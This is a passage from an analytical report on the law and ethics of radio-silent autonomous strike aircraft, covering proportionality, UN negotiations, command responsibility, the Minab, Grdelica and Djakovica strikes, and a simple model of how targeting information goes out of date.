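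On either view, the military reason for silence has to be specific to the mission. For example, if the enemy can detect transmissions only during the last hour of the route, going silent at midnight would give up ninety minutes in which the staff could have sent a new image and received the aircraft's reply. A transmission near the target might also endanger only the aircraft, since it has no crew. The commander may count the loss of the aircraft and the failure of the mission, but would find it hard to give them the same weight as a pilot's life.

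The commander should also compare the silent flight with realistic alternatives. The staff could have another sensor watch the valley and pass updates to the aircraft, send a crewed aircraft, or wait for better information. Each has drawbacks, and the brigade's crossing at 05:00 may rule out waiting. The staff should record why they rejected the alternatives, because after a bad strike it is easy to call every other option impracticable.

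Radio silence is a weak reason for leaving out a way to cancel the attack, because the aircraft can still receive orders. The planners might have another reason, such as a fear that the enemy could forge an order, but they would have to defend it separately. If several autonomous weapons are available, the Red Cross thinks the duty to minimize civilian harm may require using the one that people can stop quickly.

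### The rules applied to versions A, B and C

In version A, people can carry out all four parts of verification before take-off. But the building's legal status may change more easily than a tank's. In an example from the British manual, an enemy headquarters stops being a military objective once the unit has moved elsewhere. If the building is a school where soldiers were sleeping at 22:00, they could leave at midnight, and the aircraft would then bomb a civilian school. So although the aircraft does less of the work in version A than in the other versions, the legal conclusion behind the mission may be the most likely to no longer hold by the time of the strike.

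Proportionality is easier to judge in version A, because the staff know where the bomb will land and can study who is normally nearby between 02:30 and 02:50. They have to estimate civilian harm for that time, when an office next door may be empty and the houses across the road full.

In version B, the six tanks are military by nature, so their legal status is fairly stable. It is difficult to tell whether tanks found later are the same six. The Norwegian manual requires attackers who lose sight of a person to identify that person again, and the same reasoning applies to tanks that nobody has tracked since 22:00.

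Sari observes that a homing weapon moves towards machine selection if people widen its search until it may accept any member of a class. The requirement in version B for at least five tanks close together and within 1 km of their earlier position therefore has a legal purpose. It keeps the aircraft confirming a choice people have made, and it keeps the strike close to the place for which they assessed the civilian harm. The fuel store needs a separate assessment because a fire there could spread well beyond the distance the staff considered for a tank.

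Version C relies most on the aircraft, which identifies each vehicle itself. The ICRC considers an attack indiscriminate if civilian vehicles in the area "could reasonably be expected to trigger" a strike. The estimated chance of at least one false match among the 12 lookalikes in the valley was about 22%. The ICRC gives no percentage at which a strike becomes reasonably expected, but a commander who had seen this estimate would struggle to call a strike on a lorry unforeseeable.

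Proportionality causes a further problem, because nobody knows beforehand which vehicle the aircraft will attack or what will be next to it. Sari argues that the rule does not even apply until the weapon has chosen a particular target. He sees three ways to comply at that point:

- The weapon can send its sensor data to people, who then assess the likely harm. Radio silence rules this out.
- The weapon can make the assessment itself. Sari reports near-universal agreement that this rule is among the hardest to apply, and that current systems lack the judgement it requires.
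- The weapon can break off whenever it detects a risk to civilians.

Breaking off is therefore the only realistic choice for version C, and a good one for the other versions when the aircraft has a suitable camera. Version B, for example, forbids an attack if any other vehicle is within 200 m. Sari warns that such rules make a weapon much less useful, and that avoiding all damage to civilian property is harder than avoiding people. In a valley full of barns, the aircraft might have no target it was allowed to attack. Such rules also fail to protect people the camera cannot detect, such as a family asleep under a roof.

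The aircraft carries two bombs, so the staff must also decide whether to judge the strikes separately or together. The ICRC allows commanders to judge a strike's advantage as part of a larger attack if the strikes serve one defined aim, such as breaking up an air-defence system. Otherwise, each strike needs its own justification. If the aircraft finds three suitable vehicles and destroying any two would bring a similar advantage, the law favours the two whose destruction is least dangerous to civilians. A program that ranks the vehicles only by military value does not meet that duty.

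### The UN text and the November conference

The UN expert group (GGE on LAWS) has tried to turn some of these conditions into an agreed text. Its draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), provided that states should be able to anticipate and control the effects of autonomous weapons. It mentioned limits on "the types of targets, duration, geographical scope and the number of engagements", which are almost the same as those in the engagement envelope for version C. The draft set no maximum for any of them, so it is a useful checklist for planners but doesn't tell them how large an area is too large.

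The December draft also restricted autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature. That restriction was gone by July, according to the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), in which the ICRC asked states to restore it. The July draft kept a ban on using these weapons where their effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law of war requires. For version C, this ban could matter more than the checklist, because a commander who doesn't know how many lookalikes are in the valley can hardly anticipate the effects.

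The drafts did not resolve the disagreement between Sari and the Red Cross. The June draft called for "assessment of legal obligations by a human". Sari points out that this could require people to make every legal assessment themselves, or only require a person to answer for the assessments. A silent version C would be much easier to reconcile with the second meaning.

Delegates revised the text again before adopting it on 4 September. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists the final report as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, separately from the drafts of July and 3 September. Anyone citing the UN text to support a plan should use the final report, since it may omit a limit that appeared in an earlier draft.

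The next decision fell to the treaty's review conference in November. Many states wanted it to start negotiations on a binding protocol. Jurist reported that Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, had counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. But the conference decides by consensus, so opposition from powers including the United States and Russia prevented a negotiating mandate.

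In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026), who plainly favours a treaty, describes how the proposal weakened during the last night. At about 02:00 on 21 November, the text still contained a proposal to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By 03:30, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

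The expert group will work on an instrument in 2027 and 2028. Jurist reports that states will decide whether to make it binding only after the drafting. The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided over the conference, called the result a "significant step forward", while the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. Commanders who plan silent missions during those two years will most likely have no new treaty limit on area or duration, so they will have to justify their own limits under Article 57 or the equivalent customary rules.

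## Who authorizes the mission, what they must know and who answers for it

The commander who signs the authorization at 23:00 has to justify the mission's limits, though other people have proposed most of them by then. Analysts, planners, a lawyer and a programmer have each contributed part of what the commander approves, and each has had a chance to object.

### The people behind the signature

In deliberate targeting, the staff study a target and schedule the attack in advance. Dynamic targeting follows much the same steps faster, for targets that turn up too late to plan for. A silent mission is deliberate in form, because people have to settle everything before the aircraft goes silent. But the staff of the invented mission have only an hour between the image and the signature, so they work at closer to dynamic speed.

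*Autonomous weapons* (2018), an article by the researcher Merel Ekelhof on a Red Cross blog, describes one deliberate strike from briefing to bombing, drawing on interviews and conversations with more than 50 practitioners. An F-16 pilot has orders to bomb a military compound at night, in heavy rain and thick cloud. Intelligence staff, legal advisers and a commander have already vetted the target. Before take-off the pilot receives a description of the target, its coordinates, the aim point, an estimate of civilian harm, a recommendation on bombs and a weather forecast. The pilot flies to the release area, the aircraft's computer suggests when to release the bomb, the pilot presses the switch, and satellite guidance steers the bomb. The pilot probably never sees the compound, and does not gather intelligence about it or carry out a legal analysis.

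Ekelhof would ask how the whole military organization controls the critical decisions, which many people make at different stages. She concludes that it may be a mistake to ask whether the pilot controls the weapon. Roorda (2015), in *NATO's Targeting Process*, similarly argues that the essential restraint lies in the planning and in the decision to launch a particular weapon on a particular mission.

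On this account, version A, the attack on a fixed building, looks fairly ordinary. The aircraft does roughly what the F-16 did, but without a pilot or radio contact. Ekelhof notes that pilots may often strike unseen targets without requesting approval again when the risk to civilians and friendly troops is low, which implies that they may have to request it when the risk is higher. A silent aircraft cannot request approval, so her example supports version A only where the risk is low.

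Existing practice is also a doubtful standard. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of 28 air-defence systems, argues that militaries have gradually come to accept a reduced role for operators without openly deciding to. Pilots bomb through cloud, but that does not prove that the people behind them exercise enough control.

In version B, the attack on six tanks, the work might be divided like this.

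| Person | Contribution | Power to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence analyst | Identifies six tanks in the 22:00 image and states how certain the identification is | Can decline to identify them or ask for another image |
| Target developer | Explains why the tanks are worth attacking and what is near them | Can leave them off the list or send them back for more evidence |
| Legal adviser | Advises whether the planned attack would be lawful | Can object but not veto |
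| Mission programmer | Turns the approved limits into a mission file | Can refuse to load a file that does not match the authorization |
| Approving commander | Weighs the expected harm against the advantage | Can refuse, postpone or narrow the attack |

The First Additional Protocol requires states to make legal advisers available to commanders, as *The Human Element In Decisions About The Use Of Force* (Ekelhof and Persi Paoli, 2020) points out. But *Legal Perspective from the EUCOM Targeting Cell*, an account of targeting at the US military's European headquarters, explains that advisers neither approve nor disapprove targets. The commander can overrule them, but a written objection still matters because a commander who goes ahead anyway cannot later claim ignorance of the problem.

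The programmer has more influence than the job title suggests, because turning the commander's words into settings can involve judgment. If the commander approves an attack on tanks "close together", the programmer has to choose a distance, such as 300 or 800 metres, and the choice may determine whether the aircraft attacks. The programmer should also be able to report that the software cannot express one of the commander's limits. A second person can then read the finished file back to the commander in ordinary words.

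Ekelhof observes that staff often develop and approve targets before anyone has considered which weapon to use. A target developer may therefore have assumed that a pilot would look for civilians before firing. When planners assign the target to a radio-silent aircraft, they should send the target folder back to the developer and the lawyer.

Leaders can also reject a weapon long before any mission. Work (2021), in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities*, describes LOCAAS, a small American weapon that could fly 70 miles and search 62 square miles for missile launchers. It passed its tests, but Pentagon leaders never fielded it because they thought the risk of hitting the wrong target was too high, especially in longer or wider searches. A data link would have solved the problem, but it would have added cost and given opponents something to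 attack.

### What the commander has to understand

Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, generally favours autonomous weapons, but he thinks anyone who authorizes one needs to know enough about its expected performance, the target, the surroundings and the possible presence of civilians to judge whether the attack is lawful. For a radio-silent mission, that includes knowing how the aircraft recognizes targets, how often it makes mistakes in similar conditions, what it does by default and how old the information is.

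In version B, the commander must know whether the software looks for these particular six tanks or any six tanks. In version C, the commander must know which civilian vehicles the software is most likely to mistake for air-defence vehicles. The commander does not need to understand the mathematics of image recognition, but should not authorize the mission if nobody on the staff can provide this information.

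An average error rate is of little use if the tests took place in different conditions. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) reports that Maven, the Pentagon's software for finding possible targets in images and video, has trouble with snow, dense foliage and decoys, and that its accuracy can fall below 30% in deserts where the weather changes the landscape abruptly. People can reject the targets Maven proposes, but nobody could correct a radio-silent aircraft with the same weakness.

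The commander should ask for the number of tests as well as the result. Suppose the staff report that the software made no false matches in 50 tests against lorries in similar terrain. Software with a true false-match rate of 6% would still get through 50 independent tests without a mistake about one time in twenty. With 12 lookalikes in the valley, a 6% rate would mean a 52% chance of at least one false match, compared with 22% at the 2% rate assumed earlier. To rule out rates above 2% with the same confidence, the testers would need about 150 tests without a mistake.

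The staff can check whether the commander understands the defaults by asking what the aircraft will do in specific cases, such as when it finds four tanks, or when fog covers the tanks but not the fuel store. A wrong answer shows that the mission the commander intends to authorize differs from the one in the file.

The age of the information is hard to see because one folder can contain facts of very different ages. The image may be from 22:00, the list of occupied houses from the spring and the map of friendly units from that afternoon, so each needs its own date and time. A Pentagon manual on developing targets warns that a lack of due diligence can in extreme cases have "negative strategic repercussions for the United States", according to *Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy* (Aftergood, 2016). Commanders rely on that diligence because they cannot repeat the whole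 investigation in the last ten minutes.

### Devitt's advance control directive

In the chapter *Meaningful Human Command*, philosopher and cognitive scientist Kate Devitt proposes organizing this preparation through an "advance control directive". The commander approves this document before deployment, and it governs what an autonomous system may do during a stated period when people cannot intervene.

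Devitt's model is the advance care directive, in which patients state what treatment they would want if they could no longer decide for themselves. These directives carry more legal weight when the patient was well informed and had long discussions with medical experts. A patient who agreed because of misleading information has not made a fully valid choice. Similarly, Devitt argues that a commander given incomplete information to suit somebody's agenda cannot be morally responsible for the result.

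Devitt's proposed directive would describe the system, the conditions it can work in, the missions it may carry out, the legal obligations and the commander's goals and attitude to risk. Much of this already belongs in a good engagement envelope. The directive would also distinguish the functions the manufacturer designed from the behaviour the commander authorized, and specify what records the system keeps. Devitt sets no limits on area or time and does not endorse any particular weapon. She argues only that if using an autonomous weapon is justified in some case, a directive should set out the justification so that others can examine it.

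The commander would prepare by working through simulations with lawyers, engineers and operational experts. Devitt wants the simulations to change the speed of events to suit human attention. They would speed up an uncrewed boat's crossing of an empty ocean, which is so dull in real time that people stop paying attention, and slow down automatic defences against a cyberattack, which react too fast for anyone to follow.

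A simulation of a silent strike needs to run both faster and slower than real time. The invented mission lasts 200 minutes from take-off to the end of the attack window, most of them uneventful, and the commander could watch it in ten minutes at twenty times normal speed. The software might accept or reject a vehicle in a fraction of a second, and the simulation could slow this down to show what the camera detected, what the software compared it with and how close it came to the opposite result. The staff could also blur the camera image or add errors to the aircraft's position, as some military simulators already allow.

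Even at that speed, six full flights would take up the whole hour between the image and the signature. Most rehearsals therefore have to happen earlier, on typical valleys and tank formations, leaving time on the night for the few questions specific to this target. Devitt expects militaries to build a library of earlier directives and simulations. This would save time, but busy staff might be tempted to copy answers from earlier missions.

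The medical comparison is weakest on consent. Patients decide what may happen to their own bodies, and their consent is a large part of what makes treatment, or its refusal, legitimate. A commander, however well prepared, decides what may happen to other people who have not consented, such as the family asleep in the valley. Devitt considers a related objection, that commanders do not put themselves at risk by signing, and replies that they risk legal responsibility and lasting moral distress. Those risks may well make commanders careful, but they do not give them the authority that patients have over themselves. The authority to attack has to come from the law of war. Only the standard for an informed decision carries over from the medical comparison.

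A medical directive also has a doctor or relative to interpret it, who looks at the patient, considers what the patient would have wanted and applies the document to a situation it may not quite describe. Nobody does this aboard the silent aircraft, which has only the document. Devitt acknowledges that research has often failed to link even medical directives to the outcomes that matter, because conditions near the end of life change quickly and few conversations go deep enough to cover them. She replies that people can limit a machine to functions they can plan for, and that it will not change its mind about the agreement. This reply works best when people can also limit the machine's surroundings, and is less reassuring in a valley where any lorry driver can change the situation.

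### When an early judgement is hollow

The military case for planning depends on the time that an early decision gives people to think. Ekelhof writes that deliberate targeting allows more rigorous analysis than dynamic targeting, in which a pilot may receive too little information to know the type of target. Decisions under pressure also have a poor record. Work cites an analysis of US operations in Afghanistan, which found that mistaken identification caused about half of the civilian casualties inflicted by US forces and that people made most of those mistakes. He also blames mental overload for the 1988 USS *Vincennes* disaster, in which the American warship's crew shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. A commander who authorizes a strike from a desk at 22:45, with a lawyer present, should make better decisions than people under that kind of pressure.

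But the hours before a strike help only if someone uses them to examine the target. Software that proposes targets can save a lot of staff time, which commanders can use for closer checks or for more targets. Evidence from recent wars suggests they have often chosen more targets. Airwars quotes an Israeli intelligence source on Lavender, software that at one stage marked 37,000 people in Gaza as potential targets. The source spent about 20 seconds on each target and described the human contribution as only "a stamp of approval".

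US figures suggest similar pressure, although they do not measure review time directly. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then head of the agency that runs Maven, said in 2025 that it could make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour. If 20 people shared the checking, each would have 72 seconds per decision. Whitworth also said that a 20-person team using Maven and related software had outperformed the 2,000-strong targeting staff of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If performance means the number of targets handled, each person now handles at least 100 times as many.

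Some 1,000 targets were hit in the first 24 hours of the war that the United States and Israel fought with Iran in 2026, according to *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, an article from the Canadian think tank CIGI. That number alone does not show that anyone was careless. At ten minutes per review, 20 people could review 1,000 targets in a little over eight hours, and staff may have prepared many of the targets long before the war. The strike on a girls' school at Minab seems to have resulted from outdated intelligence more than from AI. To judge the reviews, an outsider would need to know how long people spent on each target and how many they rejected.

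The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, part of the House of Representatives, took up some of these concerns at its 16 September hearing, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). It heard from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and three other witnesses. Witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control, because AI leaves less time to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). In November, *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) proposed questions about AI targeting and civilian protection for lawmakers to ask Pentagon officials.

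Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said that humans will always choose what to shoot and when, while AI turns work that took hours or days "into seconds", Democracy Now! reported. Retired general David Deptula told Task & Purpose that what matters most is whether AI only supports or controls the kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it. That distinction is sound, but it depends on how people use the support. If the analyst accepts the software's identification of six tanks after 20 seconds and everyone else relies on the analyst, the software has in practice chosen the target.

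Several signatures can make such a decision look better checked than it is. Suppose the analyst, the developer, the lawyer and the commander each examined the image independently and caught half of all wrong identifications. Only one error in sixteen would get past all four. If the last three read only the analyst's summary, half of the errors would get through, although the file would carry the same four signatures. In the AI Now Institute's *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*, the institute's chief scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, warns that people tend to accept AI recommendations "without corroborating that evidence".

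A reviewer can look for signs of this. If a commander signed twelve missions between 22:50 and 23:00, each received 50 seconds on average. If the staff approved the last 200 proposals without changing or rejecting one, either the proposals were all very good or nobody was really checking them. The reviewer can also check whether anyone besides the analyst opened the image.

### What survives when the aircraft is lost

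After a bad strike, investigators want to know what the aircraft detected and why it attacked. Its onboard log would normally show this, and under Devitt's proposal the system would provide that record when communications resume. But if air defences shoot the aircraft down on the way home, the log is lost or captured, along with the camera images, the match scores and the aircraft's estimate of its own position.

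The staff still have whatever records they kept from before take-off. These should include the 22:00 image, the target folder, the legal advice, the signed authorization, the test results and an exact copy of the mission file and software. They also have a list of the messages they sent after midnight, but no proof that the aircraft received them. Later satellite images may show where the bomb landed, and witnesses may remember what time it landed.

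Investigators can then compare the plan with the result.

| Finding | Likely explanation | Whose work to examine first |
|---|---|---|
| The bomb hit the planned position, but that was the wrong building | Faulty intelligence or a copying error | The analyst and the target developer |
| The mission file allows more than the commander signed | A programming error or an unauthorized change | The programmer and whoever checked the file |
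| The bomb landed outside the attack area or time window | A navigation error, a software fault or enemy interference | The designers, the testers and the planners who set the margins |
| The bomb hit a civilian lorry within all the limits | A false match | The testers and the commander who accepted the error rate |
| The bomb hit the right target, but civilians had arrived since 22:00 | Outdated information | The staff who judged how long the information would stay valid |

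The comparison may not show why a bomb hit the wrong object. A bomb on a lorry inside the attack area might mean that the software mistook the lorry for an air-defence vehicle, or that it aimed at a real one and missed. Investigators can run the stored software on simulated images of a similar lorry. An attack in the simulation would make misidentification more plausible, but they could not rule it out even without one, because nobody knows how the lorry looked to the camera at 02:31.

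Planners could let the aircraft transmit a short record once it has left the defended area. They would have to weigh the risk of detection against the risk that, without the record, no one would ever learn why people died.

Evidence can be missing because of gaps in the records on the ground, as well as because an aircraft is lost. On the night of 2 February 2024, US forces attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, and a senior US official said that machine learning had helped identify targets. One strike killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. When Airwars and *The Independent* asked two years later whether AI had contributed to his death, a military spokesperson first said there was no sign of it, then that the military had "no way of knowing". Airwars had reviewed hundreds of US assessments of civilian harm and found none that examined the technology used to choose the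 target. A military can keep records on the ground whether or not the aircraft returns.

### Who answers for a bad strike

The law makes it hard to convict anyone for an honest mistake. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, prosecutors must normally prove intent and knowledge. A commander who authorized an attack on six tanks and killed villagers by mistake did not intentionally attack civilians. Judges in some cases from the former Yugoslavia also accepted recklessness, which might cover a commander who knew the valley was full of objects that looked like tanks and authorized the attack anyway.

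Under the legal doctrine of command responsibility, commanders are criminally liable for crimes by forces under their control if they knew or should have known of them and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. The doctrine requires a crime by another person, and an aircraft cannot commit one. It would apply if a programmer deliberately extended the attack area to include a village and the commander ignored a warning about it. If the commander approved that area, however, the commander would be directly responsible for that decision.

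Negligence fits most silent missions better, although it usually leads to military discipline and seldom to a war-crimes trial. In 2015 the crew of a US gunship mistook a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, for another building and killed at least 42 people. The US military disciplined 16 people but brought no criminal charges, on the grounds that nobody had meant to attack a hospital. For a silent mission, the list of what a commander must understand could serve as the standard of care. Even if the aircraft is lost, an investigator can check whether the commander requested the error rate, noticed the age of the image and knew the default action.

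The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that some autonomous weapons would leave nobody to blame for the deaths they cause, a problem philosophers call a responsibility gap. The programmers may have warned users that the weapon could choose wrongly, and the more autonomous it is, the less its choices reflect their work. The commander ordered the mission but did not choose the victim. Punishing the machine would be pointless because it cannot suffer. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons is unethical, because a war can be just only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it.

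Sparrow had in mind machines that learn and act for reasons of their own. Versions A and B are nothing like that, because people chose the building and the tanks. Version C comes closer, because nobody can predict which vehicle the software will accept. Work's reply is that when the outcome of an attack is uncertain, "humans must take responsibility for the uncertainty". A commander who knows there is a 22% chance of at least one false match and sends the aircraft anyway has chosen to impose that risk on the lorry drivers. An artillery officer does something similar by firing shells that scatter.

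Sparrow rejected the comparison with artillery because a shell does not select its target. That difference matters if the commander has to answer for the machine's choice as though it were the commander's own, but much less if the commander answers for imposing the risk, which was a human choice made at 23:00. Work's reply depends on honest figures. If the testers hid failures and the real chance was 52%, much of the blame belongs to them.

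Others would spread responsibility more widely. The Modern War Institute's *What Is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway?* describes a hypothetical autonomous strike that kills six noncombatants and argues that investigators should look beyond the operator to the designers and the planner who sent the weapon there. This follows from Ekelhof's account of control, and it helps prevent what the researcher Madeleine Elish calls a moral crumple zone, in which the nearest human takes the blame for the failure of a whole system. But spreading responsibility over many people can leave each with too small a share for anyone to be held accountable. For example, the analyst may have been fairly sure, the lawyer may have relied on the analyst, and the commander may have relied on both. Devitt considers making a team collectively responsible and insists on tying each use of force to specific people. A good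 plan can share responsibility and still tie it to specific people by recording who decided what and naming one commander who answers for the whole mission.

Some strikes will kill a civilian, such as a lorry driver, even though everyone was careful and the risk was lawful. Nobody deserves punishment in these cases, but the state that sent the aircraft can still investigate, explain what happened and pay the family, even where the law does not require payment. Al-Rawi's family received a letter of condolence that did not describe the circumstances of the strike, and according to his brother, the US military paid them nothing.

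## How the decision goes out of date and how it can be withdrawn

A commander can check everything at 23:00, and the aircraft can still kill the wrong people at 02:30. An investigator has to establish when the error arose before blaming the delay. The information may already have been wrong when the commander signed, the situation may have changed afterwards, or the aircraft may have misread an unchanged scene. Only an error caused by a change in the situation results from the delay, because an earlier take-off would not have corrected a wrong map or a weak camera.

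Some well-documented strikes show the difference. One used a cruise missile, and the others were carried out by crewed jets in radio contact with their headquarters. They are good evidence about how targeting decisions fail, but only indirect evidence about radio silence, because none involved a silent uncrewed aircraft.

### Minab: wrong for at least nine years

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, at least one US missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. Airwars identified 123 children who died there, all 13 or younger. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died.

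The school building was once part of the adjacent Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps naval base. *Amnesty’s research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) traces the change in satellite images. In October 2013 the building was inside the base's perimeter. By 28 October 2016 a wall separated it from the base, it had three gates of its own, and the guard posts beside it were gone. An image from 1 December 2025, 89 days before the strike, shows people outside the school. On the day of the strike, the building was still intact at 10:23, and the provincial governor said the strike happened at 10:45.

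A preliminary US military inquiry found that American forces were probably responsible, according to Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* (2026). The Defense Intelligence Agency still labelled the building as part of the old base, and officers at US Central Command reportedly used that label to produce target coordinates without checking it against current images.

The pictures used for the target were seven years old, according to a New York Times report cited in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. If that figure is right, old pictures are only part of the explanation. A picture from about 2019 would already have shown the wall and the gates, and Amnesty found what looked like school paintwork in images from 2017 and 2018. An analyst noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a software tool that was not connected to the official target database.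 Staff reviewed the site several times after that, but nobody corrected the database entry. People kept trusting its label for the site, which was older than the pictures.

The decision was much more recent than either. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that human reviewers would have looked over the targets 24 to 48 hours before the strike. In a letter to the defense secretary, Kaine (2026), a US senator, complained that the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target". Each revalidation gave the target a new approval date without any new information, so the latest date made the strike seem more current than it was. The decision age at Minab may have been only a day or two, while the information age was at least seven years.

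Cohen, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, reports for CNN that senior commanders bypassed database warnings that intelligence on possible targets in Iran was severely out of date. Two of his sources said they did it for "expediency". The alerts were part of the platform staff use to develop targets, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. A silent mission should put a date on every fact, but because people can bypass warnings, an expired date also has to block the approval until a named person overrides the block and writes down why.

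Much of this account depends on unnamed officials, because the Pentagon has published no findings. A general from outside Central Command reportedly submitted a first version of the investigation in April. By early July, according to Cohen, nobody had ordered the standard final stage of damage assessment, in which analysts review all the intelligence on a strike. Associated Press (2026) found no final official account after more than 120 days. In October the Pentagon planned to withhold the report until after the midterm elections, according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026), and it does not appear to have come out by early December. The satellite images are firmer evidence, and they show that the error occurred years before the authorization.

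Minab is the closest case here to version A of the invented mission, the strike on a fixed building. People chose the coordinates, and nobody was on board to look at the building and object. A live radio link would probably have made no difference to the first missile, because nobody on the other end knew the target was a school.

Three missiles hit the compound, according to Just Security. After the first, the principal reportedly moved the pupils into a prayer room, which the second then hit. Reassessing the attack after the first missile might have mattered for the later ones, but it is still unknown whether anyone did so or whether the launch crews had programmed all three in advance. A radio-silent aircraft carrying two bombs raises the same problem, since nobody on the ground can assess the first hit before the second bomb falls.

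### Grdelica and Djakovica: seconds and minutes

On 12 April 1999, during NATO's air war against Yugoslavia, a jet attacked a railway bridge at Grdelica in southern Serbia. A crew member guided the bomb from many miles away, watching the bridge on a five-inch screen. While the bomb was in the air, a passenger train came onto the bridge. The bomb cut one of the train's five carriages in half, and at least ten people died.

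General Wesley Clark, NATO's commander, said that the pilot saw the train less than a second before the bomb hit, too late to divert it. His figure is open to doubt. NATO showed the cockpit video to the press at three times its real speed, according to a German newspaper report cited in Amnesty International's *NATO/Federal Republic of Yugoslavia, “Collateral Damage” or Unlawful Killings?* (2000). Ekkehard Wenz, a German critic, argued in a technical report that the crew had considerably longer. A committee that reviewed the bombing campaign for the prosecutor of the ICTY, the UN court for the former Yugoslavia, concluded that even on Wenz's estimate the crew probably had less than seven or eight seconds.

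The first bomb at Grdelica is a fairly clear case of a situation that changed after the decision. The decision went out of date in seconds, while a person was watching. In the invented mission, nobody can watch through the aircraft's camera for two and a half hours. But delay does not fully explain what happened at Grdelica. Trains run on fixed tracks and mostly to a timetable, and Amnesty argued that the attacking aircraft or another one could have flown over the area to make sure that no train was coming. If that was feasible, the planning was at fault before the crew released any bomb.

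The second bomb is harder to excuse. The controller realized that he had hit a train and that the bridge was still standing. The aircraft circled back, and he aimed at the other end of the bridge. Smoke hid the view, the train had slid forward, and the bomb hit it again. According to Clark, the pilot "believed he still had to accomplish his mission". Amnesty thought the attack should have stopped after the first bomb hit the train. The committee's members disagreed about whether the second bomb was reckless, though the committee recommended against an investigation. The crew had new information, time to turn the aircraft round and full control of the weapon, and still did not withdraw the decision. A recall link on a silent aircraft depends on people at headquarters who might behave the same way.

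Two days later NATO aircraft attacked vehicles near Djakovica in Kosovo, killing about 70 to 75 people, many of them refugees. One pilot identified a large convoy as military at 12:16, and the bombs fell at 12:19. The identification was only three minutes old, but it was wrong because the pilots had misread the scene from about 15,000 feet. NATO said later that vehicles that looked like tractors on the cockpit video had looked military to the naked eye.

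The ICTY committee's reconstruction also shows how long a withdrawal took, which is rarely recorded. At about 12:40 someone questioned the target, saying that Serb forces did not usually travel in convoys of that size. At about 13:00 an order suspended the attacks until someone could verify the target. This took about twenty minutes with working radios at both ends, as long as the whole attack window of the invented mission.

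| Strike | When the error arose | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| Minab, 2026 | At least nine years before the strike | Information already wrong at authorization |
| Grdelica, first bomb | While the bomb was in flight | Situation changed afterwards |
| Grdelica, second bomb | After the crew knew about the train | Crew saw the change and continued |
| Djakovica | As the pilots looked at the convoy | Misread scene |

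The second bomb at Grdelica fits none of the three causes. It shows that even correct, up-to-date information does not stop a strike unless somebody acts on it.

### A simple model of ageing

The part of the risk that comes from delay can be roughly calculated. A decisive change is one that would have made the commander refuse the attack, such as friendly troops taking over the position. Suppose such changes occur at random at a rate of 5% an hour, a figure chosen for illustration and not taken from any real target. With a rate of r per hour, the chance of at least one decisive change in t hours is 1 − e^(−rt).

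For a strike at 02:30, four and a half hours after the image, that gives about a 20% chance of a change. Suppose someone observes the target again at 02:15 and can stop the aircraft if anything is wrong. Only a change in the last fifteen minutes would then go undetected, and the chance of that is about 1%.

The 20% builds up in stages, and people can do different things about each.

| Period | Chance that the first decisive change falls here | What people can still do |
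|---|---|---|
| 22:00 to 23:00 | 4.9% | Take another image before the commander signs |
| 23:00 to 00:00 | 4.6% | Change or cancel the mission over a two-way link |
| 00:00 to 02:30 | 10.6% | Send a one-way message, if the aircraft can receive it |

About a quarter of the risk accumulates before the commander authorizes the strike. If the tanks in version B drove off at 22:40, the information was already wrong at authorization, even though the image was only an hour old. A new image at midnight would cut the risk from 20% to about 12%.

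The model also sets a maximum age for the image. A commander who considers a wrong strike nine times as bad as a right one is good needs at least a 90% chance that the target is right. At 5% an hour, and if nothing else can go wrong, information meets that threshold for about two hours and six minutes. For a strike at 02:30, it would have to be collected at 00:24 or later, when the aircraft is already silent. This commander should not send the aircraft unless something can update or stop it during the silence. One who considers a wrong strike only three times as bad could rely on an image up to five and three-quarter hours old, so the 22:00 image would be recent enough.

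These results depend heavily on the assumed hourly rate of change. At 1% an hour, the chance of a decisive change in four and a half hours is about 4%, and at 20% an hour it is about 59%. The observation at 02:15 may also miss some changes. If it detects only four in five, the risk of an undetected change is nearly 5% instead of 1%.

### When a constant rate is wrong

Changes are often more likely at some hours than at others, which a constant rate does not reflect. Schools fill up in the morning and empty in the afternoon, and farmers start work at dawn. If intelligence staff know that the tanks have orders to leave at midnight, the rate is close to zero before midnight and the change is nearly certain after it, so an average over the night would be misleading. Planners who have a timetable should use it instead of a constant rate.

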